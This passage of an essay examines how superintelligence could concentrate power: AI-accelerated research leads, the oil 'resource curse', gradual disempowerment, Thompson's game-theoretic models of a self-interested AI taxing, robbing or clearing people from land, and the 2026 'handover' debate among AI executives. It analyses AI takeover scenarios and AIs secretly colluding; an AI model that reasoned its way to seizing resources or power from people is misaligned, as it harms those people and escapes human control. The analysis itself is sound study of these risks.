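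Zuckerberg's remedy is to build enough data centres that companies can devote most of their compute to people's own goals and still have enough left to compete in self-improvement. But having most of the compute is not enough if the rest is used 100 times as efficiently. The remedy works only if efficiency improvements reach ordinary users' agents quickly, and a company that discovered one would have a strong commercial reason to delay releasing it. It would help if several companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, as Meta hopes.

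### Will the gaps stay small?

AI is already speeding up AI research, which could turn short leads into long ones. In May 2026, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration. It later examined the company's internal data. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

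At double speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration that would turn six months into five years, and it doesn't give a company anywhere near enough power to overthrow a government. Rivals may be speeding up too. A company that sells its best coding model to the public also sells it to its competitors' engineers, so the acceleration widens gaps mainly when a company keeps its best tools or discoveries to itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may have been sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how large the lead is.

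Bottlenecks could also limit the acceleration. Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed how much AI helps Anthropic's staff, and a discussion of that analysis gives an example. If a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding can only double the team's output. The limit rises as AI takes over choosing experiments and interpreting results, and disappears if AI can do the whole job. Experiments would still need chips, which favours whoever owns the most chips.

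Several close rivals might also stop limiting one another's power. In *AI 2027*, the competing AIs of two superpowers secretly make a deal because both AIs prefer that to war. Human executives could reach a similar agreement, dividing up markets or countries without consulting the people affected.

The *AI 2027* team now recommends slowing the race. Rodriguez and Cox describe its follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment and spreading power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has several companies in several countries advance slowly, so that none gets too far ahead for the others to catch up. In *AI 2027*, engineers on both sides thought they could verify such an agreement, but the talks failed because neither government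 trusted the other or wanted to look weak. Inspectors able to shut down any large data centre would also hold considerable power, and a faction that captured the inspectorate could stop its rivals' research while continuing its own.

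## Would governments keep sharing once they no longer need workers?

A government can stop sharing its country's wealth without a coup. In the town with the automated factory, the council could legally let the households' cheques fall behind prices for twenty years, and the founder, whose taxes pay for the cheques, would welcome it. People who fear this outcome think governments have looked after ordinary people largely because they needed them.

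### Votes as a concession

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that much of the spread of democracy in nineteenth-century Europe was a concession by elites who feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the vote in Britain in 1832, had told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent the need for revolution.

Money would have been a simpler concession than the vote, but in the theory it wasn't enough because households couldn't trust landowners to keep paying. Suppose landowners face a serious threat of revolt one year in ten and prevent it each time by giving every household $1,000. That averages $100 a year, while a revolution would leave each household $300 a year better off for good, even after the damage. The landowners can promise to pay $1,000 every year, but everyone knows they will stop once the threat passes. The vote is a more believable offer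 because it lets the households set taxes in quiet years too. Landowners who would lose everything in a revolution may prefer to pay those taxes, but in the theory they send in soldiers instead when force would cost them less.

Industrialisation strengthened the threat of strikes and revolts by workers. Trammell and Ho point out that it brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, which made strikes easier to organise. Superintelligence and robots would weaken the threat again by making strikes pointless and revolts easy to put down.

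Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so their concern is whether it can outlast the threat of unrest that produced it. The theory offers some reassurance, since in it elites granted the vote because it would be hard to take back. But it was hard to take back partly because people would have struck and rioted to keep it. The theory also fits some cases less well than others. Women won the vote in many countries where nobody expected them to revolt, which suggests that beliefs about fairness also played a part.

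### Income that needs nobody

Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI applies this reasoning to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, a country's power has depended on a strong economy, which has depended on educated people with some independence, who demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. China has tried to get rich without granting democracy and, on this account, has only partly succeeded. With cheap AI labour, a government could have a strong economy without needing those people. Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where AI income supports everyone much as oil income does now, but nobody can rise through their own work.

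With Luke Drago, Laine later called the problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many researchers think oil brings. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Its rulers will pay for wells, guards and a road to the port, but they gain little from a new secondary school, because educated citizens don't increase oil production and may ask for elections. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to see similarly little benefit in schools and hospitals.

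Oil states have not all behaved like this. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 young children died in 1971 and only 9 in 2010. The figure for Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. That supports the bargaining theory, but it gives little reason to hope that AI-rich autocrats will be generous. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to remove the threat of revolt, and they put more faith in democratic institutions that exist before the AI wealth arrives.

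### Losing influence without a takeover

In both these accounts, rulers decide they can do without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no ruler or machine tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they have needed people to function, and that competition would gradually remove that need.

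Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. A shop sells coffee people like because they have wages to spend on it. Firms that let AI choose suppliers and investments would outcompete firms that wait for a manager's approval, and investors would shift money to them. As wages shrank, producers would have less reason to care what households wanted. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but command a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so food becomes unaffordable even while GDP booms.

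The less familiar cultural argument is that if AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without keeping its human followers alive or well. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. People would have good reasons to let AI take over this role, since an AI companion is more patient than most friends and a personalised song costs almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence over the countries around them. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody chatbot personality from 2023 that later models picked up from news stories and posts about it, and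 they say it did little harm.

States have depended on people's taxes and on their cooperation as soldiers and officials, and AI could replace both. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and voters would need another AI to explain those laws.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that voters who use the government to protect their incomes only shift the burden onto the state. A family that loses a $60,000 salary and receives a $60,000 benefit has the same income, but it now depends on a government that no longer needs its taxes. The companies that automated the family's work can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising. If they win lighter rules, they can automate more jobs and have more to spend on the next campaign. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping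 this.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people as a whole would not end up with nothing. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those at more than 50 per cent. This assumes that AI systems don't sabotage the people they work for. The paper concedes that wealth would become very concentrated. A household without shares would still depend on the government's goodwill.

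*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. These could well conflict, because millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might elect a government that slowed AI progress.

### What oil did to democracy

No country lives on AI yet, so the evidence comes mainly from countries that live on oil. The political scientist Michael Ross published the most influential statistical study in 2001. He scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997, and adjusted for income, earlier scores, the size of the Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of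 food and other crops had no such effect. That fits the bargaining theory, since farms employ many people and bring governments little easy money.

Ross's results also suggest that rich countries are at much less risk. He estimated the effect of a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year from a country of 20 million people. Within five years, the country would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

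Comparing countries with one another can mislead, however, because oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country with its own past. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that the usual comparison treats Venezuela as a country that would have developed like Denmark if it hadn't found oil. They prefer to compare it with neighbouring Colombia, which had hardly any oil and was also poor, racially divided and authoritarian when Venezuela struck oil in 1917. Both countries became democracies in about 1958. Haber and Menaldo also studied treasury records, some of which go back to the early nineteenth century, and found that dependence on oil or minerals neither helped nor harmed democracy.

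Haber and Menaldo reached the same conclusion in a 2011 article with data from 1800 to 2006. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed those data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without. After 1980, dictatorships without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference was fivefold when oil states were defined as those producing at least $500 worth of oil per person, instead of $100. Haber and Menaldo had observed that most resource-rich states grew more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross replied that other states had moved much further toward democracy in the same years.

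Their explanation is that a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from poor countries' oil until the 1970s. Then nearly every oil exporter in the developing world nationalised its industry, and rulers could use the income to keep taxes low and pay their supporters.

If oil money props up dictators, they should weaken as it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many places during this period, but relative to the general trend among these countries, the gain after 15 years was still about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased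 at around the same time, as the theory predicts. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, but it would be surprising if that happened in so many countries.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, still doubt that there is a general curse. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, the Middle East's have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed outcomes. Smith and Waldner think the apparent curse comes largely from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies survive.

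Oil money probably has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it can destroy an established democracy in a rich country. Norway, Britain and the United States all found large amounts of oil and kept holding elections.

### Where AI income differs from oil income

AI income would resemble oil income in the ways that matter most to the theory. It would come from a small number of very expensive sites that need few workers, and a government could collect it from a handful of companies without asking most citizens for anything.

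But most AI profits now go to private companies. Most oil profits did too before the 1970s, and during that period oil seems to have done democracy little harm. Based on Andersen and Ross's evidence, the danger to democracy grows when governments start collecting the money, as they would have to do to fund a basic income through taxes. That doesn't mean companies should keep the profits, because they could use them to buy political influence.

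AI companies also have to compete, and a rival can overtake an AI model within months, whereas an oilfield stays where it is and keeps producing. If competition pushed prices down, much of the benefit would go to customers as cheap services instead of becoming government revenue. People would still need some money to buy these services, along with food and housing.

Other differences make AI more worrying than oil. An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and clerks, but AI might replace them. Oil income falls when prices crash or wells run dry, and in the 36 countries that passed peak production, politics opened up as the oil declined. AI income might never decline. Even Norway's government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so it still needs a working population to pay much of the rest. No country on record has needed its people as little as a fully automated state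 would, so the oil studies can't rule out that such a state would behave much worse than any country they covered.

### People the market does not value

Trammell and Ho think the bargaining theory may be "too fatalistic" because rich countries already support elderly and disabled people. Public pensions alone cost the average rich country roughly 8 per cent of GDP. They also explain how the payments could continue even if everyone involved were selfish. A rich citizen who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. As long as everyone expects this to continue, nobody gains by being the first to stop paying.

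The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks, though. Pensioners vote in large numbers. Many have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most worked for decades and feel they have earned their pensions. Younger voters also expect to draw a pension one day. In a fully automated economy, people would keep their votes, but after a generation hardly anyone would have a working relative or a record of past contributions. The owners of the machines would not expect to need a basic income themselves.

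Trammell and Ho's mechanism also depends on how many taxpayers there are. If one of a million taxpayers cheats, the rest can easily afford to prosecute him, but if three companies pay nearly all the tax and agree to stop, almost nobody is left to fund the prosecution.

Foreign aid is a harder test of generosity, because the recipients can't vote in the countries that pay, have seldom worked there and can't threaten them. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in 2024. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, and the people who relied on its clinics abroad had no say. As long as their votes counted, jobless citizens would be in a much stronger position than aid recipients abroad.

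### One per cent of a much larger economy

Sharing would also become cheaper relative to the size of the economy. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold, 1 per cent of it would be $12 trillion, or about $1,450 a year for each of 8.3 billion people. That is $4 a day, which would be enough to end extreme poverty, but nobody in a rich country could live on it. Giving every family of four $60,000 a year would take about 10 per cent of the tenfold economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent would provide about $14,500 a person, or $58,000 for a family of four.

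These figures are in today's dollars and assume today's prices. If AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, $58,000 might pay for unlimited films and medical advice but not for a house.

The argument that a generous country would fall behind a ruthless one is weaker if sharing takes only a small part of output. Suppose a country that reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent a year, and growth falls in proportion to the share of output given away. A rival that gives 1 per cent of its output to its people grows by 29.7 per cent, and after twenty years the ruthless country's economy is only about 5 per cent larger. If the rival gives away 10 per cent, the gap is about 60 per cent, which could decide a war. Governments under military pressure might therefore keep a small payment and cut a large one.

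It helps less against indifference, since an owner who could end poverty with 1 per cent of his income still has to want to. In a country with thousands of rich owners, a few generous ones might give enough to support everyone, but they could stop as easily as the founder could stop sending voluntary cheques. Elected governments are more dependable because voters can punish them. Alexander suggests asking AI companies now to build models that put the government's orders above the company's. That would help a government collect its taxes, but the models would also obey a government that had stopped paying its citizens.

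### How to tell which view is right

Both views predict generous payments at first, because the people who lose their jobs early will have votes and many relatives who still work. They differ about what happens later, as governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue. In 2022 taxes on company profits supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would expect governments to neglect their people more as their reliance on AI companies approaches Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil. If the strength of institutions matters instead, established democracies should hardly change, and the damage should appear mainly where courts and elections were already weak.

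Researchers could test this by running the 2022 oil study in reverse, following each country's democracy score as its AI revenue rises and comparing it with similar countries that automate later. Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital, and on the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Those statistics would show whether people were losing influence, but not whether their benefits were at risk.

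The most informative benefits would be those paid to people who have never had a job and whose parents don't have one either. The bargaining theory would look much weaker if their payments kept up with average income through a recession and a change of government, and stronger if their payments fell behind while pensioners' payments held up. Neither result would settle the question while people still staffed the police and the army, because governments would still need some people's cooperation. A country that automated those jobs too would provide the clearest test, but if the result was bad, its citizens might no longer have any way to change it.

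## Could people prosper if AI systems held the power?

If AI systems ran the state or owned most of the economy, people could not vote them out or outspend them. People still live well under such AI systems in several of Tegmark's outcomes, including the libertarian utopia and the benevolent dictatorship. But an AI would need a reason to let people live well. It might benefit from keeping them productive, or it might care about them.

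In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that a superintelligence's self-interest could be enough for people to prosper. He imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that people own. He then removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time.

### Punishing theft, or running from it

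At the start, people are still strong enough to punish the AI. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and after a theft people decide whether to respond, for example with a fine or a cut in its electricity. The AI's payoffs are ranked like this:

S > E > −P

The AI gains S if it steals and goes unpunished, gains E if it trades, and loses P if it steals and people punish it. People lose H if they put up with the theft and C if they recover the zinc and punish the AI, so they punish it only if C is smaller than H. The AI can work this out beforehand, so it trades if it expects punishment and steals if it doesn't.

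Suppose tolerating the theft would cost people $8 billion. If punishing the AI would cost them $3 billion, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. If the only effective punishment is to shut down the power grid at a cost of $20 billion, they will tolerate the theft. People who expected ten more thefts might shut down the grid anyway to deter them, but this model has only one round.

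Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can't stop it from taking their zinc, but they can move some of their production into a rival's territory. If the AI is patient enough, it does better by taking a modest share every year than by taking everything once and driving people away, so the AIs compete for people by stealing less from them.

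Moving to a rival AI helps people only if life is better there. Thompson assumes this, perhaps because the rival needs less zinc or is kinder. If every AI took everything newcomers owned, or if the AIs agreed not to compete for people, moving would gain people nothing. People also can't take a farm or a mine with them.

### A ruler that wants more next year

Suppose one AI dominates and people have nowhere else to go. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. If the ruler takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce much next year. A dominant AI might therefore tax people rather than take everything they produce.

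Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax it could collect instead. Its patience is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, and a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while robbery is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes people if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose a person produces $100,000 a year. The AI can rob them, taking all $100,000 in the first year and $10,000 in each later year, or it can collect $40,000 in tax every year. It will choose the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. With δ at 0.9, the tax is worth $400,000 to the AI and robbery is worth $190,000. With δ at 0.5, the tax is worth $80,000 and robbery is worth $110,000.

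Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it would have backups and no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers hope would make them seek less power, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

But even an AI that can live forever may be impatient. It has little reason to wait if it expects a rival to displace it next year, or if it can reinvest what it takes at a very high return. If its robots double in number every year, $50 worth of robots now becomes $100 worth next year, so $100 next year is worth only $50 to it today. That makes δ 0.5, at which the AI in the example robs people.

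Even a patient AI might not leave people rich, because its tax would leave them only enough to make further production worthwhile. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, under which the AI would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output in the long run. A taxing AI might also commit to a fixed rate so that people would feel safe investing more. People might keep a good deal of what they produced if that made them work much harder, but they would probably get very little if they would work just as hard for it.

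### Paying before the goods exist

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no stake in what they might produce later. People can respond by making only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

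If buying the goods is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 7, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 70 per cent as much as immediate delivery. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they stay poor. In theory, people who are paid in advance do better than they would under the taxing monopolist, because they receive the full price.

I find this the least convincing of the four models. Once the AI had the goods, it could take its payment back, unless it had paid with something people had already used up, such as medical treatment. The model also leaves out forced labour, which is an obvious option for an AI so much stronger than its suppliers.

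Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### When the land is worth more than the work

All four models assume that people produce something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it might leave the mining to them because its computing power would be more valuable for, say, interstellar engineering.

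That is a good argument if supporting people takes no resources from the AI. But people need farmland, housing and electricity, and the AI could use the land and energy itself. With capable robots, it could probably build a mining machine that needs far less land and energy than a miner and his family.

Suppose the patient AI in the example (δ = 0.9) has another option. It can take everything a person produces in the first year, then spend $100,000 to clear them off the land and use the land and energy for its own data centres. The table shows each choice's total value to the AI per person.

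| What the AI does | Land and energy worth $5,000 a year to it | Worth $50,000 a year | Worth $120,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes people every year | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Robs people but leaves them on the land | $190,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| Robs people, then clears the land | $55,000 | $460,000 | $1,090,000 |

When the land and energy are worth $5,000 a year, the AI taxes people, as Thompson predicts. When they are worth $120,000, more than the person produces, clearing the land brings in more than twice as much as taxing. The AI clears the land even at $50,000, which is less than the person produces, because it could collect only $40,000 in tax.

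A more patient AI can also be worse for people. With land and energy worth $50,000 a year and δ at 0.5, the AI would get $110,000 by robbing people and leaving them where they are, and $100,000 by clearing the land as well. An AI this impatient would leave them poor but alive in their homes. A patient one would remove them, because clearing the land costs money now and pays off later.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests people could pay it to stop, and would have more reason to pay if the harm were greater. But they can't pay more than they have. A person who produces $100,000 a year can't outbid a use of the land worth $120,000 a year, however badly they want to stay.

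The dollar figures are invented, and the real ones would probably favour people at first, while the AI still needed electricians and miners. They would get worse for people as robots became cheaper. Much later they might matter less, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people. It would also gain almost nothing from their work, so even a slight concern for people could decide whether they survived.

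### An AI that wants people to do well

An AI that cared slightly about people might keep them alive, but running the world for their benefit would take far more. The AI would need to know what people want as a group. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and thought more clearly.

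Nobody can write down what humanity wants as a list of instructions. A farmer in 1500 could not have asked for antibiotics, and governments that were certain they knew what humanity wanted, such as the Marxist-Leninist ones, did enormous harm. The AI would have to keep revising its understanding as people and technology changed. It would also have to resist putting its own security first, even though more resources and control would help it achieve almost any goal. Nobody knows how to guarantee any of this, yet its designers would have to get it all right before the AI took power, because a ruler with the wrong goals would be unlikely to let them try again.

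Most people want some control over their own lives, and many want humanity to direct its own future. If they still wanted this after reflection, even a sincere AI would have to decline to rule them, or at least let them dismiss it, to serve them faithfully. On reflection, people might instead prefer excellent government to self-government, much as a patient prefers a surgeon's judgement to their own. But they might not be able to refuse the AI's rule the way a patient can refuse an operation.

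### The handover dispute

In November 2026, executives of leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give AI this kind of power. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) calls a future in which people live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct a "handover". She quotes Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

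Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that much of the industry silently expects AI to take over running governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

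*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November (Mills, 2026), describes a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It attributes this account to people familiar with internal discussions. The report also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

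In a passage she cited from a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. A person's income would then depend on an AI's judgement of them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

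Mills contrasted these views with statements by two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought some tasks might need limits too, especially building the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without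 substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Outsiders disagree about how to read Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Unnamed employees' views are not company policy, and executives competing for the same customers have commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

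All three executives publicly reject handing society over to AI, so their plans matter more than their public statements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further than most statements by accepting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable way to keep people in charge of a superintelligence. He knows of only one alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence.

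Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough for a single car, but less clear for a city that lets AI dispatch ambulances, assess benefit claims, schedule the courts and draft the budget. Each of these is a task, but together they make up much of what a city government does, and people could gradually lose their influence without voting to give it up. To keep control, people would have to be able to take each task back, so some of them must still know how to do it and be able to notice when the AI does it badly.

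### Comfortable and dependent

People living well under a benevolent AI would share in income, because they would receive part of what the machines produce, but they would not share in ownership or control. Under Thompson's taxing AI, they wouldn't share in income either, because the AI would take part of what people made themselves and leave them the rest.

Shared income alone could still be worth a lot. Someone with $60,000 a year, superb medical care and no need to work would live better than almost anyone in history. Arguably, each person would also give up very little, since a single vote among 150 million almost never decides an election.

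The larger loss is the power of those millions of people to act together, for example to remove a government that cuts their incomes or repeal a law that turned out badly. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people will keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controls it allows them to. If the AI controlled itself, they would need its permission. A group of friends who wanted to found a town with different rules could ask, and an AI that cared about them might well say yes. If it said no, neither they nor their grandchildren would have a court or opposition party to turn to.

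## How would sharing the income or the ownership work?

If people keep the power to decide, they still have to choose what to share. A government could send people money and leave the machines with their present owners, or it could give people some of the machines. Trammell and Ho think the debate about redistribution after AGI is largely the same as governments' long-running argument over whether to help poor families with cash or food stamps, with capital in place of food.

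### From a cheque to a switch

Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people, starting with the least.

| Scheme | What goes in | What people get | Who can stop it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | Whatever the owners choose | The owners | Owners lose interest or fall out with one another |
| Universal basic income | Taxes | Regular cash | The government | A later government cuts it, or the tax base moves abroad |
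| Sovereign wealth fund | Taxes, resource income or company shares | Dividends or public services | The government and the fund's managers | Officials divert the returns or use the votes for themselves |
| Universal basic capital | Shares that the state buys or obtains from companies | Dividends, and perhaps votes | Company managers, or a government that confiscates shares | People sell too early, or small owners never act together |
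| Capital with an off-switch | Machines that each citizen owns and can shut down | Income, and the power to halt production | Anyone who can disable the switches | Accidents, hacking or sabotage |

Under a basic income, people can influence companies only through the politicians they elect. They could also borrow against future payments and end up with nothing to live on, so a government might ban such loans, as the United States does for Social Security. Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, would avoid that problem but leave people less choice about what they receive.

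A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's votes and dividends. The state keeps these rights if the company moves abroad, just as the households in the town keep their shares. With universal basic capital, each person holds these rights directly. A company's rules could let small shareholders veto certain changes.

The obvious weakness of sharing ownership is that people can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a few dollars or entrusted them to investment funds that collapsed, and managers and a few rich investors ended up with much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would have slowed this, but it would also have stopped hungry families from raising money.

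### Capital or cash?

Someone with a basic income can use it to buy capital, such as bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or can buy none and rely on future payments. An 80-year-old with a leaking roof may have a better use for $5,000 than a stake in a data-centre company. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital anyway.

People might save too little or invest badly, because they grew up in a world where they could rely on wages and a helpful state. The state might also invest for them more cheaply. A public fund could buy into private firms that are closed to small savers. The state could probably fit machines with off-switches sooner than millions of small shareholders could get companies to do it.

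The remaining reason is that one person's decision to sell can harm everyone else. Suppose the founder of the automated factory offers each of the town's 1,000 households $500 for its voting rights. A single household almost never changes the result of a vote, so each one gains by selling. Once the founder has a majority of the votes, she can stop paying dividends to every household, including any that refused to sell. Trammell and Ho compare wide ownership of capital to wide ownership of guns, which the American Founders thought would protect even the owners' neighbours from an oppressive state.

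Cheap AI advice would weaken the first two reasons, because an adviser could invest each household's money and coordinate its votes with the neighbours'. It would do less about the founder's offer, which is a good deal for any household that expects the others to accept. The danger that accepting poses to others is therefore probably the best argument for giving people capital they can't sell, but it only supports giving them shares with real voting power. Holders of shares like the ones Anthropic sold to the public can never outvote its co-founders, so such shares would give households a firmer claim to income but hardly any control.

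### Where the money would come from

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes how the best tax base would change in two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of total output, is:

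(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the capital share is 40 per cent, a 77 per cent tax on wages raises the most revenue, 46 per cent of output. If the capital share is 80 per cent, even a 91 per cent tax on wages raises only 18 per cent of output. American governments now collect about 25 per cent of GDP from all taxes, so at the higher capital share a wage tax could no longer pay for what they already do.

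Korinek and Lockwood would next tax consumption, as most rich countries already do through value-added tax. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace every American tax. A basic income of $12,000 for every American would cost roughly another eighth of GDP and raise the rate to about 56 per cent.

They prefer taxing consumption because a tax on the returns to capital discourages saving. If someone invests $100 at 10 per cent for 30 years, it grows to $1,745. A consumption tax that doubled every price would halve what the money could buy both now and later, so the saver could still buy about 17 times as much by waiting. A 50 per cent tax on the returns would reduce them to 5 per cent a year, and the saver could buy only about four times as much by waiting. With less reason to save, people would finance fewer machines, and there would be less output to share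 later.

A new consumption tax also falls on existing fortunes, because it reduces what they can buy, but it collects nothing until the owners spend. The richer family in the earlier savings example spends only $9.4 million of its $47 million income, and the tax would leave its investments and political influence alone. Trammell and Patel's worldwide capital tax is meant to address that problem. Very high consumption taxes would also push people into evasion and black markets. Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital if consumption taxes can't go high enough.

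They prefer to tax economic rents, meaning returns above what someone needs to make an activity worthwhile. A tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and a monopoly may still find its business worth running after a heavy tax on its excess profits. But it is hard to tell those profits from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded, and a government that taxed that reward by mistake would discourage future investment.

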